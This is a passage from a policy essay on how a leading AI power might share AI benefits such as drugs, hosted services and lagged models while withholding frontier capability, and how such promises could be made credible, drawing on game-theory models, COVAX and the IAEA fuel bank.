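Judging each product separately misses their combined effect. Better tutoring, cheaper logistics and faster programming all raise a country's output, and its government can tax that output to pay for weapons and laboratories.

Suppose the leader's economy and the rival's start at the same size, and the leader's grows by 6 percent a year. The rival's grows by 3 percent without shared AI and by 5 percent with it. After ten years, the rival produces 21 percent more than it would have without sharing. If it spends a constant fraction of output on its armed forces, its military budget is also 21 percent larger. After twenty years, the difference is 47 percent.

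The usual reply is that power depends on relative position, so the rival's absolute gain doesn't matter if the leader gains more. In this example, the rival falls to 75 percent of the leader's output after ten years without sharing, and to 91 percent with sharing. The leader pulls ahead either way, so it could share a good deal and still improve its position, as long as it keeps the better technology for itself and uses it.

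This reply is correct but incomplete, because the leader has still given up 16 points of advantage. Total output is also only a rough guide to power, since a smaller economy can concentrate on a few weapons. The rival can make the same calculation. If its government mainly wants its citizens to be richer, it may be pleased with 5 percent growth, but if it fears its neighbour's army, it will notice that it is falling behind.

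Economic growth affects military budgets slowly, so it is the main concern for a leader that wants to stay ahead for a generation but not a concern for one that only wants two extra years for safety work.

### Ranking the offers

The table orders the main options by how cleanly they separate from frontier capability, starting with the cleanest.

| Benefit | What the recipient keeps if the supply stops | What a hostile recipient could do with it |
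|---|---|---|
| Finished medicines | Its stock, and the right to make more if it has a licence | Very little |
| Repairs to software | The repaired software | Resist some of the leader's spying |
| Narrow hosted services, such as a tutor | What people have learned | Little, unless users can reach a general model underneath |
| Money | Whatever it has bought or saved | Buy weapons, and any AI inputs that nobody controls |
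| General hosted models, including coding agents | Programs and answers already produced | Speed up military work and AI research, as far as filters allow |
| Rented compute | Any model it has trained | Train and run models of its own until the lease ends |
| Chips in a national data center | The chips | Train and run models for as long as the chips last |
| Weights of a frontier model | The whole model | Copy it, remove its safeguards and run it wherever it has chips |

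Money is the hardest benefit to place, because a small health grant belongs near the top but a permanent share of the leader's AI profits could pay for an army. A rival with AI laboratories would also gain more from the lower rows than a country without them, so the leader might reasonably offer China only the first three rows and a close ally the first seven.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* proposes something similar for American export rules, which would let tools for medicine, disaster response and climate science move more freely than frontier models built for military or surveillance use. This is workable for narrow tools but gives little guidance on general models, because they aren't built for a single use.

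### Medicines

By the end of 2025, drugs designed with the help of AI had reached the later stages of human trials. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the biological target for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, and to design the molecule. In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Xu and colleagues reported a trial of the drug in 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. In December 2025, Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two much larger final-stage trials. The drug's designers used software that combined machine learning with physics simulations, so whether AI discovered it depends partly on what counts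 as discovery.

A leader can't promise such drugs on a schedule. AI can shorten the search for a promising molecule, but researchers still have to wait to see what it does in people, and only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. Each country's regulator then has to approve the drug, someone has to make enough of it, and clinics need staff who can prescribe it.

Price can matter more than any of this. In 2000 a year of combination treatment for HIV cost more than $10,000 per patient. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered the same drugs for $350, and for most African patients the lower price determined whether they could get treatment. If AI finds a cure for a common disease, a leader's most useful offer may be a licence for foreign factories to make it. The licence would be hard to take back once the factories were running, and granting it would reveal nothing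 about the model.

The leader's government usually doesn't own the patent, so it would have to buy the rights or pay the company to lower its price. Clare and colleagues point to Gavi, an alliance through which donors subsidise vaccines for poorer countries, and to advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a product if somebody develops it. Either could work for AI-designed drugs without new institutions.

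For now, finished drugs are also most of what the leader can share in this field, because developers restrict the biology features that a foreign laboratory would need to design its own drugs. Rentosertib was trialed in China, so the United States can't assume it will be the only country with new medicines to offer.

### Last year's frontier

A leader could offer everything after a delay instead of choosing between products. Under this time-lagged offer, other countries get what was the frontier a year earlier, and their access improves each time the leader advances. The leader stays ahead, and the recipients know that they will get something better later.

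Such an offer gets cheap quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

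Suppose a frontier service costs $100 per person per year. Giving it to all 280 million Indonesians would cost $28 billion a year. If prices fell at Epoch AI's rate, service of the same quality would cost about $2.2 billion a year later and $170 million the year after that, which is within the range of an ordinary aid programme. People would probably use it more as it got better and cheaper, so the bill would fall more slowly.

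The delay also eases the problem that serving a large population takes more chips than training a frontier model. If the whole 13-fold saving came from more efficient models, Indonesia would need about 5,000 H100s instead of 65,500. It would take 5,000 H100s more than a year and a half to perform 10^26 operations, compared with 45 days for 65,500. But some of the saving comes from faster chips and lower prices, which don't reduce the computing power the country would have to hold.

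An American model offered to other countries a year late may not be worth much to them. The best open Chinese models are only some months behind, so a government that waited the year could by then have downloaded something better. A one-year delay makes sense only if the offer includes what a download lacks, such as free hosting, local-language support and help using the model in schools and clinics. Otherwise the delay has to be shorter than the gap between American and open models, which means the United States could withhold each model for only some months.

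Some dangers also outlast the delay. A year gives software companies time to fix the flaws that a new model can find, which makes the model less useful for hacking systems that are kept up to date. Human bodies can't be patched like software, so advice that helps someone make a dangerous virus is about as harmful a year later, unless governments have used the time to stock vaccines and improve detection. A leader could therefore relax its cyber filters on an older model well before its biology filters.

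### Why governments want their own infrastructure

Many governments want data centers and models of their own, even when a foreign service would be cheaper and better. Clare and colleagues trace this to a worry about dependence. If a country's hospitals, banks and tax office rely on AI from abroad, the supplier's government can demand concessions, as countries that control oil or financial networks already do. A government may also find it hard to regulate a model that foreigners build and run. And it may want local companies to earn some of the money by running data centers or building products on top of a model.

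Recent events, including the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, have strengthened the case. According to an article in Just Security, America's move away from rules-based export policy in the race for AI leadership is leading India to hedge against relying heavily on American technology. India was already supporting applications that its own developers build on open models, which no foreign government can switch off.

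Owning the hardware gives a country only limited independence, because replacement chips will come from the same few suppliers and a data center is of little use without skilled engineers. Still, a government that owns some chips and has a copy of an open model can keep essential services running during a dispute. By the earlier estimate, a country of five million people would need only about 1,200 H100s, too few to train a frontier model in any useful time. Such a reserve would meet part of the demand for independence at little risk to the leader, but it would not satisfy a government that wants to build frontier models.

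American analysts disagree about how far to accommodate these wishes. Omaar (2025), in *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, urged the government to promote an alternative to "AI sovereignty" based on openness and competition. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the government to take partners' demands for sovereignty seriously. Competition protects customers against a single company. When Fable 5 disappeared in June, its users could turn to other American models. But a cautious foreign minister also has to plan for an order covering every American supplier, and competition would not protect customers against that.

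### What the United States offers

The main American offer is the American AI Exports Program, which the administration now calls the American SI Exports Program. It began with an executive order, and its purpose is commercial and strategic: to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' AI. Groups of companies, called consortia, propose packages that the government then promotes abroad. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each standing package to cover five layers:

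- chips, servers, cloud services and other hardware
- systems for preparing data
- AI models
- security
- applications for particular fields, such as health care or farming

The government presumes that hardware meets its American-content test if at least 51 percent of the value comes from the United States. Americans must normally own and control at least 51 percent of the company behind the model. No member or subcontractor may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. Eligibility depends mainly on who is selling and who is buying. The list of possible applications includes defence alongside education and agriculture, so the program doesn't try to separate civilian benefits from military power.

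Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia in November. American diplomats will present the consortia's packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The business software company Salesforce, for example, offers AI agents that run on its own cloud and use both its own models and those of other companies. A second phase opened for applications on November 30 and lets companies propose single deals without covering all five layers.

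A buyer gets a supplier that the US government has vetted, and possibly a faster decision on export licences and an introduction to American lenders. The International Trade Administration doesn't guarantee any of these, or even that the licence will be granted. The November rule on chips put Indonesia under a licence requirement in the same week that the department named the consortia, so an Indonesian ministry can now order from one of the consortia and still have to wait for permission to receive the chips, unless an American company owns the data center.

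The program lets a foreign company supply the model or most of the hardware only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its own country. If Washington decided that it served American interests, an Indonesian developer could provide the model for Indonesia's schools, but not for Malaysia's. Training for local workers is an optional part of a proposal. This offers little to a government that wants to develop its own industry, though it is better than a service with no local involvement.

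The program is also an offer to customers who can pay. The Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, approved only about $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023, according to Clare and colleagues. The program can refer buyers for larger loans, but a loan for a data center is of little use to a clinic that can't afford a subscription. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the government to support affordable projects that fit the importing country's own goals and constraints.

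Winter-Levy and Tawil think the program leaves too many decisions to industry. They want the administration to pick the markets that matter and back deals there with serious buyers. In rare cases, where only the government can remove an obstacle, they would have officials turn a foreign partner's needs into a specification. American companies would compete to meet it, and the partner would choose the winner. They would limit this approach because officials may misread what the partner wants or steer companies towards projects with poor commercial prospects. They also admit that some difficulties would remain under any design. If the government supports only deals that wouldn't happen without it, many of those deals will have no sound business case. And the countries where American support could change the outcome are often the ones that most want to keep buying from both the United States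 and China.

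## Making the offer credible

Suppose China accepts an American offer to stop trying to build frontier models in return for the best AI services for its hospitals and licences for its factories to make new drugs. Ten years later, its AI laboratories have closed and their researchers have moved to other work. The United States no longer needs anything from China, so a president could raise the price of the service, attach conditions or end it, and China could do little in response. A Chinese government that foresees this will probably turn the offer down.

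Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The leader wants to make a promise that it will later have a reason to break, and the rival can foresee this. Successful denial makes the problem worse, because the further the rival falls behind, the less the leader has to fear from breaking its word. Third countries face a milder version. Indonesia, for example, was never going to build a frontier model, so it gives up less by accepting the offer, but it also has less leverage if the service stops.

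### A race in which the leader can share

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, used a mathematical model to ask when such a bargain can last without a higher authority to enforce it. Two states race towards "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation for good. Each has a stock of ordinary AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts with more. In each period:

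- Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and yields a discovery with a fixed probability.
- Research may also cause an accident, which harms both states, whoever caused it.
- Each new discovery at the frontier has a fixed chance of being the breakthrough, which ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take.
- If the race continues, the state that is ahead decides how many of its discoveries to share.

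A discovery that only one state has is worth α to it in every period. Once both have it, each gets α/2, so sharing halves the discovery's value to the leader from then on. The state that makes the breakthrough gains a fixed amount in every later period, and the other state loses a fixed amount.

If the two states ignore each other's past behaviour, they usually race until one wins or one falls so far behind that it gives up. But they can sometimes sustain a bargain instead. The rival does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the rival does any research, the bargain ends permanently and they race.

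The leader is then sure to reach the breakthrough first, while the rival gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader tries new things and the rival copies what has worked. The leader keeps sharing because the rival is still close enough to resume the race.

### Why payments unravel

The leader could also pay the rival to stay out of the race. This works in some versions of the model, sometimes where sharing technology doesn't. With payments, a race also becomes less likely over time as the gap grows. But Stafford and Trager also found cases in which the growing gap prevents an agreement from the start.

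In an example with invented numbers, winning the race rather than losing it is worth 100 to each state, and keeping the bargain lowers the leader's payoff by 10 each period. If the rival would have a 0.4 chance of winning a race, keeping the bargain avoids an expected loss of 40 for the leader, so the leader does better to continue even if it expects to give up 30 by sharing for three more periods. If the rival's chance is only 0.05, the expected loss is 5, which is less than the 10 the leader would give up by sharing for one more period, so it stops sharing.

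If the leader shares technology, the gap stays the same and the rival's chance of winning stays at 0.4. If the leader pays money instead, the rival falls further behind in each period it does no research, and its chance of winning drops to, say, 0.25 and then 0.05.

| Period | Rival's chance if it races now | Value to the rival of racing now | Value of taking 10 and racing next period |
|---|---|---|---|
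| 1 | 0.40 | 40 | 10 + 25 = 35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 25 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 5 | None, because the leader has stopped paying |

The rival can work out that the payments will end in period 3, so in period 2 it would rather race. The leader knows this and has no reason to pay in period 2. The rival can work that out too, so it races in period 1, when its chances are best. A single large payment at the start wouldn't help, because the rival could take the money and race anyway. The example leaves out the cost of racing, which would make waiting more attractive.

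In the full model, technology sharing works and payments fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. Quick discoveries widen the gap fast, so the rival can predict fairly well when the payments will stop. If discoveries are slow, the payments may last long enough to be worth accepting. Ordinary AI progress is quick at the moment, but people disagree about how far off the breakthrough is, if there is one.

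### When the leader keeps its word

Sharing technology works only under certain conditions. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a rival that is far enough behind gives up without any offer. If they are worth a great deal, there is no gap between the two states at which both will keep the bargain. If their value is in between and the stakes of the breakthrough are high enough, the gap has to be neither too small nor too large. A rival that is very close would rather try to win, and one that is very far behind can't frighten the leader into sharing.

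In one of Stafford and Trager's worked cases, research yields a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and one discovery in ten is the breakthrough, so a state working alone would need 25 periods on average to reach it. The winner gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. If the rival is one discovery behind, it prefers to race. If it is two behind, both states keep the bargain, and if it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing. When the loser loses only 1 a period, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because it has less to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement easier.

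China lags by some months, but nobody knows how many of the model's discoveries that represents, so it is impossible to say whether China is in the workable range. It is clearer that slowing China down with chip controls would at first make China more willing to accept a bargain, and after that make the United States less willing to keep one.

However, if accidents are harmful enough, the leader keeps sharing no matter how far behind the rival is, because a reckless rival with no chance of winning can still do damage. A leader that seriously fears a foreign laboratory losing control of an AI system therefore has a reason to keep its word, whatever the rival's chance of winning.

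Neither state needs perfect information about the other. In one extension of the model, the rival can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology, although an accident would reveal the research. For some parameter values, the rival gains by cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. But if the breakthrough is many periods away, or accidents are likely or costly, the rival does better to accept the technology and not spend money on secret research.

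In another extension, the rival can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader has to share something on a fixed schedule. This can work too, but bad luck can make it collapse. If the leader makes no discoveries for a while, the gap may close, leaving the leader with nothing to share when the next transfer is due. The rival can't tell this from cheating. Stafford and Trager add that, in practice, hiding discoveries means giving up sales of products that use them.

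This shows that such a bargain is possible, but not that real governments would agree to one. The model has only two states, and neither can attack the other or sabotage its research. Many models have equilibria that nobody has seen in practice. The closest historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Stafford and Trager discuss at length. It involved many states and a weapon that already existed.

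### Are services and medicines a kind of payment?

In this model, the leader shares knowledge of how to build AI. That is power sharing, which a policy of withholding frontier capability is meant to prevent. Such a policy would instead offer hosted services, medicines and perhaps money, none of which keeps the rival close enough to resume the race. Chinese doctors could use an American model for ten years without any Chinese engineer learning how to train one. Stafford and Trager mention access to a hosted model, alongside payments, as another way to compensate a rival without giving it the underlying knowledge, but they don't analyse it separately.

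If this is right, the offers safest for the leader are also the ones a rival has least reason to believe. But there are some reasons to doubt that the inference is so strict.

A rival can learn from hosted services. A coding agent speeds up the rival's research, and developers can train their own models on the agent's answers. Both would make the capability gap grow more slowly than it would if the leader gave cash. But the leader can switch the agent off just when the rival decides to race again, so the rival can count only on what it has already learned.

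The rival may also keep its own capability. In the model it stops all research, but Stafford and Trager note that a real agreement could permit research in related areas that isn't too close to the forbidden technology. China could keep its laboratories, engineers and chip industry and give up only the largest training runs. Its threat to return to the race would then depend on its own spending, and the United States could offer services and medicines without handing over knowledge. But the United States would get less restraint from China and would have to check that China kept to the limit.

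China has not agreed to stop anything, and its developers are still racing. Its threat therefore remains intact, but the United States gets no restraint in return for the benefits that reach China.

### Is commercial interest enough?

A simpler reply is that the leader needs no special commitment, because its companies make money by selling AI. In the illustration, sharing costs the leader 10 a period. If selling the service earned it 10 a period instead, the leader would lose money by stopping, even when the rival had no chance of winning. Payments unravel because they cost the leader money, so a profitable export doesn't have this problem. Companies also have a reputation to protect, since a hospital that loses its service without warning will tell other hospitals.

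This is a strong argument for ordinary customers in ordinary times. It is probably the main reason most foreign businesses can rely on American software. It is weaker for customers who can't pay, since nobody loses money by cutting them off. It also doesn't rule out higher prices once a customer has nowhere else to go.

The larger weakness is that the seller and the state have different interests, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed in June 2026. In a crisis, a government that believes AI will decide the balance of power may be willing to lose a few billion dollars in exports. The profit motive is therefore least reliable in the high-stakes situations that worry a rival most.

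Competition between suppliers makes up for part of this. If the United States cut off Indonesia, Indonesian companies could download a Chinese open model, and American companies would lose the market. This gives Indonesia some of the leverage that a rival in the model gets from being able to race. But that leverage depends on Chinese AI models being nearly as good as American ones. If denial left China years behind, Indonesia would lose its best alternative, and the American promise would become less credible.

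### After the leader has won

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps its last discovery to itself, and the states make no further moves after the breakthrough. The bargain rewards the rival during the race but does not cover what the winner will share afterwards. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the period after the race, and how the United States could promise not to use a decisive lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival. A promise to keep a medical service running is much smaller, but the difficulties are similar.

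A rival may doubt an offer to share AI's benefits because the penalties for breaking it could stop being a deterrent. A fine or a loss of reputation that matters today may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer and stronger. Governments also change, and a rival that trusts the current president may still doubt the next one. It may also doubt that anyone would keep their good intentions after gaining so much power.

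Patell and Guest argue that the leader gains little credibility by spending money in advance to show good faith. A leader that planned to break its promise would spend the money too, since it has even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm until it has won. Penalties that fall only on a leader that breaks its promise are more convincing, but they have to exceed what it would gain by doing so. Making the promise public creates such a penalty, though perhaps not a large one, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China.

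The problem is less severe if the rival is unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether Washington would abuse it. A partly credible promise might then be enough, and it might only have to last until the rival catches up. A partly credible promise to share benefits might also be enough, since a government can accept a service it only partly trusts if it has kept some alternative.

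Agreeing early could also help. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share some future resources while neither knows which of them will dominate. Each then has a selfish reason to want generous terms for the loser. This makes an agreement easier to sign, but the winner would still be tempted to break it. The scenario relies partly on AI tools that let countries bind themselves and on enforcement by third parties. Governments would have to set both up before they knew who had won.

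### What could bind the leader

The remedies differ in whom they bind and how much capability they release.

| Remedy | Whom it binds | Capability it releases |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts that the leader can't take back | The leader, for what it has already given | Almost none for a drug licence, everything for model weights |
| Long contracts | The company, but not necessarily its government | Only what the service provides |
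| A reserve that a third party holds | The leader, up to the size of the reserve | The contents of the reserve, to the custodian and perhaps the recipient |
| A deposit that the leader would forfeit | The leader, while the deposit is worth more than breaking the promise | None if it is money, some if it is chips |
| Domestic law | The executive, until legislators change the law | None |
| Joint ownership | The leader, if its partner holds a copy of the model or hosts the machines | Most or all of it |
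| Mutual dependence | Both sides, until one finds a substitute | None directly |

Gifts involve a trade-off between reassurance and control. A rival can rely completely on a drug licence with no cancellation clause, but the leader can't revoke it if the rival returns to the race. Giving in instalments eases this trade-off. The leader could license one new drug each year on the condition that the rival keeps to its limits. The rival would keep every drug already licensed and risk losing only future ones. If the leader broke its word after five years, the rival would have five drugs but would have lost five years of research. That would be a poor outcome for a state that fears for its security, though it might be acceptable to one that mainly wanted medicines.

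### Contracts and the COVAX vaccines

A long contract is the most familiar remedy. A health ministry could sign for ten years of service at a fixed price, with penalties if the provider stops. But COVAX, the international scheme that bought Covid-19 vaccines and distributed them among countries, showed that such contracts can fail to guarantee supply when everyone wants the same product at once.

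COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*, delivered 957 million. In January 2021 it expected to have 640 million doses by June, with 480 million of them covered by legally binding agreements. Only 105 million arrived, the trade publication Verdict reported. By September COVAX had binding commitments for up to 4.5 billion doses and had delivered 240 million, according to a joint statement from Gavi (2021) and its partners. Many of the 4.5 billion were for later delivery, so the June figures are a fairer measure of how far the contracts fell short.

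Nearly three-quarters of COVAX's early supply came from one manufacturer in India. When a huge wave of infections hit in March 2021, India banned vaccine exports, which left COVAX 90 million doses short, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*. The contracts bound the manufacturer, but the Indian government had not signed them. Meanwhile, rich countries were buying directly from other manufacturers. *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the scheme's designers had expected rich countries to buy their own vaccines but had underestimated how much and how aggressively they would buy.

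Evaluators disagree about which cause mattered more. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* mainly blames the rich countries' separate deals, while RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) attributes the shortage before 2022 mainly to dependence on a single source. In both explanations, governments with access to vaccines put their own people first.

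COVAX was some help to the countries that relied on it. The poorer participants received 833 million doses in 2021, close to their target of 950 million. Their first deliveries came in January and February, whereas new vaccines usually take years to reach such countries. But most of the doses arrived late in the year, and Cooper and colleagues say the earlier shortfall had dire consequences for vaccination. By 2022 COVAX had more doses than it needed.

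The comparison with AI is imperfect because COVAX was a buyer rather than a leader that changed its mind. Still, frontier AI runs on scarce chips, and a government facing a cyberattack or a sudden shortage would probably reserve them for its own hospitals, companies and armed forces. A promise to serve an older model would be easier to keep because running that model takes far less computing. A contract for a specific data center in the recipient's country would also be better than a promise of a fixed number of answers per month, because the leader could only break it conspicuously. The recipient would still need the leader's permission to import the chips, and American rules on that have changed repeatedly.

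### A reserve in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of reactor fuel material that a country can draw on if its suppliers cut it off. The reserve holds 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The IAEA says this is enough to make fuel that would power a large city for three years. Donors including the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates provided $150 million, which the IAEA says should cover at least 20 years of operation.

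The IAEA releases uranium only if five conditions hold:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The country can't get the uranium on the market, from another state or in any other way.
- The agency's latest report on the country found no diversion of declared nuclear material.
- The agency's Board of Governors is not considering any problem with safeguards in that country.
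- The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which also covers the uranium it would receive.

The agency's Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the Board informed. The country pays the full cost of restocking before the plant prepares the shipment. The country may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and can't enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the agency's consent.

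The donors therefore gave up their control in advance. If the United States later quarrels with a country, it can't on its own order the plant to keep the uranium. It still has some influence, because the fourth condition lets Board members delay a release by raising a safeguards problem. The bank is also for countries like Indonesia rather than for a rival like China, since nuclear-armed states don't have comprehensive safeguards agreements.

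Nobody had drawn on the reserve since it began operating in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This may be because the reserve deters political cut-offs, or equally because the ordinary market works well. The IAEA makes clear that the bank does not require any country to give up the right to build enrichment plants, though it does reduce one reason to build them.

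An equivalent for AI would be a data center in a country that both sides trust, with a copy of a good model and enough chips to run it during a disruption. It wouldn't have to be very large. On the earlier assumptions, about 655 H100s could serve one percent of Indonesia's ordinary demand, which is perhaps enough for urgent uses in hospitals. Those chips would take more than twelve years to perform 10^26 operations, so the reserve would be of little use for training a frontier model.

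The stock would be harder to maintain than uranium, which remains useful for decades. Models soon fall behind without updates and chips wear out, so the leader would have to keep supplying new models and chips, and could quietly stop. The custodian would also hold the model's weights, which a thief or the custodian's own government could copy. Stocking an older model would make this risk more acceptable to the leader and still help recipients, since a year-old medical assistant is much better than none.

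Finding a custodian might be possible. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reports that Kazakhstan has come up as a potential third-party holder of Iran's uranium in a deal between Tehran and Washington. The custodian in an AI deal would hold what the stronger state had promised, rather than what the weaker state had surrendered.

### Deposits

A third party could hold a deposit that the leader would lose by breaking its promise, instead of storing the benefit. In the illustration, when the rival's chance has fallen to 0.05, the leader gives up 30 and saves 5 by sharing for three more periods. It gains 25 by stopping, so a deposit worth more than 25 would keep it in the bargain.

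Patell and Guest consider deposits of this kind speculative and identify three difficulties. If the leader gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can break its promise the next day. The right amount is hard to set, because a sum that looks enormous now may be trivial for an economy that AI has transformed. And a leader with overwhelming military power might take the deposit back by force.

One proposed answer to the first difficulty is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Destroying them would punish the United States without strengthening anyone else, whereas seizing them would give the host a cluster for training its own models.

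Something like this may already be happening by accident in Qatar. American companies will operate chips there, and although the chips are not a formal deposit, Washington would have to consider what might happen to them before it cut Qatar off.

### Law, ownership and dependence

Congress could pass a law requiring the government to keep certain exports open, such as medical services, unless it made a specific finding of danger. This would release no capability, and a president couldn't undo it as easily as the Commerce Department can drop a regulation. But Congress could repeal the law, and much would depend on who decides what counts as danger. Presidents have interpreted limits on their war powers narrowly. Patell and Guest note that presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 without asking Congress, arguing that the operations didn't amount to "hostilities" or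 to war in the constitutional sense. Bills to strengthen Congress's role were introduced in 2014, 2021 and 2023, but none became law. A president could probably interpret a duty to serve foreign hospitals narrowly too.

Joint ownership would bind the leader more firmly. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. Other countries could import the best chips only if they accepted safety rules and inspections. Belfield presents chip access as the main incentive to take part, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase.

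Whether partners could rely on such a project depends on what they control. A vote over its decisions would give them little protection if the machines and the weights were all in Virginia, because an American government could ignore the vote. A partner with its own copy of the weights, and chips to run them on, wouldn't have to trust the United States. But it would also have the capability that denial is meant to withhold, which may be acceptable for Britain or Japan but would defeat the purpose for China.

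An article in Lawfare argues that sharing even a world-beating model with China would be effectively free, since copying software costs nothing and one country's use of a model doesn't interfere with another's. This is true of the computing cost, but the leader would still give up its advantage, a very serious loss to anyone who thinks that advantage is necessary for security or careful development.

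Mutual dependence can make the offer credible without any transfer of AI. The Netherlands can be fairly confident of access to American AI because American chip designers depend on ASML's machines, and Taiwan has similar leverage through TSMC. Indonesia has nothing comparable in the chip supply chain. China has some leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earth metals and could restrict exports if the United States cut off an AI service it had promised. This might support a limited bargain over medicines and civilian services. But both governments are trying to become less dependent on each other, and any such bargain would weaken as they succeeded.

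## Finding out whether rivals and other countries accept the line

The United States restricted China's access to chips without asking China to agree, so the Chinese government has never formally accepted or refused the line. Observers can only judge whether it would settle for less than frontier capability by looking at what it says, buys, builds and signs.

A rival accepts the line if it uses the services and products on offer and stops trying to get around the restriction. It may instead resent the line but decide that fighting it isn't worthwhile, which would serve the leader nearly as well for as long as the rival felt that way. For a third country that was never going to build a frontier model, acceptance mostly means helping to enforce the line, for example by stopping smugglers, and not switching to another supplier.

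### What would count as evidence

Statements are the weakest evidence because they are so easy to make. A government that would never accept the line will protest against a new restriction, but so will one that would settle but hopes for better terms. Suppose an observer thinks the two kinds of government are equally likely, and expects the unwilling one to protest 95 percent of the time and the willing one 85 percent. Hearing a protest should then raise the estimated probability that the government is unwilling from 50 percent to only 53 percent.

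Spending on substitutes is more informative than behaviour that costs little. If an unwilling government would spend heavily to replace the withheld technology 90 percent of the time, and a willing one 30 percent, then seeing that spending should raise the estimated probability that the government is unwilling from 50 to 75 percent. These percentages are invented for illustration.

Purchases are hard to interpret without knowing what else the buyer is doing. A rival may buy chips because it is content to depend on the leader, or because it needs them until its own factories catch up. It may refuse good chips because it wants independence, or because it distrusts this seller.

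The best evidence that a rival accepts the line would be that it could build a substitute and chose not to. This is also the hardest evidence to observe, since a country that doesn't build advanced chips may just be unable to. A signed commitment is useful if it is specific enough for other governments to tell when someone breaks it.

### Beijing's replies to the November rule

China's foreign and commerce ministries responded to the remote-access rule on November 17, 2026, the day after its release. Besides the charge of economic coercion, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, Xinhua reported. He also objected to interference in trade between China and other countries.

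In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry made the threat conditional, saying that China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on going its own way but that it hoped to resolve the dispute through consultation. The ministry also said the rule departed from a consensus between the two presidents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that Xi Jinping was about to host Donald Trump in Shenzhen and that a trade truce was due to end in January. Both would have given Beijing reason to complain loudly, whatever it privately thought of the rule.

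Both ministries attacked the breadth of the American export controls and their reach into other countries, but neither objected to export controls in general. This is consistent with a government that might accept a narrower line, though it would also be expected from a government that has its own export controls.

China has acted on such complaints before. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company they owned at least half of. Ten days later, China's commerce ministry announced new measures, according to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. One required foreign companies to get Chinese approval before re-exporting certain products that contained Chinese rare earths. The two governments suspended both sets of rules in November 2025. China's threats are therefore worth taking seriously, but China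 used this one to negotiate the suspension of a particular restriction, which does not show that it would fight every restriction equally hard.

### What China did with the chips on offer

The United States has twice offered China a chip below the frontier, and China's responses are better evidence of Beijing's attitude than press briefings are. The first was Nvidia's H20, designed to stay within the American limit on chip speed. Chinese companies wanted it, and Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, although some buyers were probably stocking up before an expected ban.

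The ban came that month, when the US government began to require licences for the H20. In July it said it would grant them after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Two weeks later China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security weaknesses in the chip. Nvidia denied there were any. Officials then stepped up earlier efforts to discourage companies from buying it, especially for government work. In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s, roughly 1 percent of the spring figure. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

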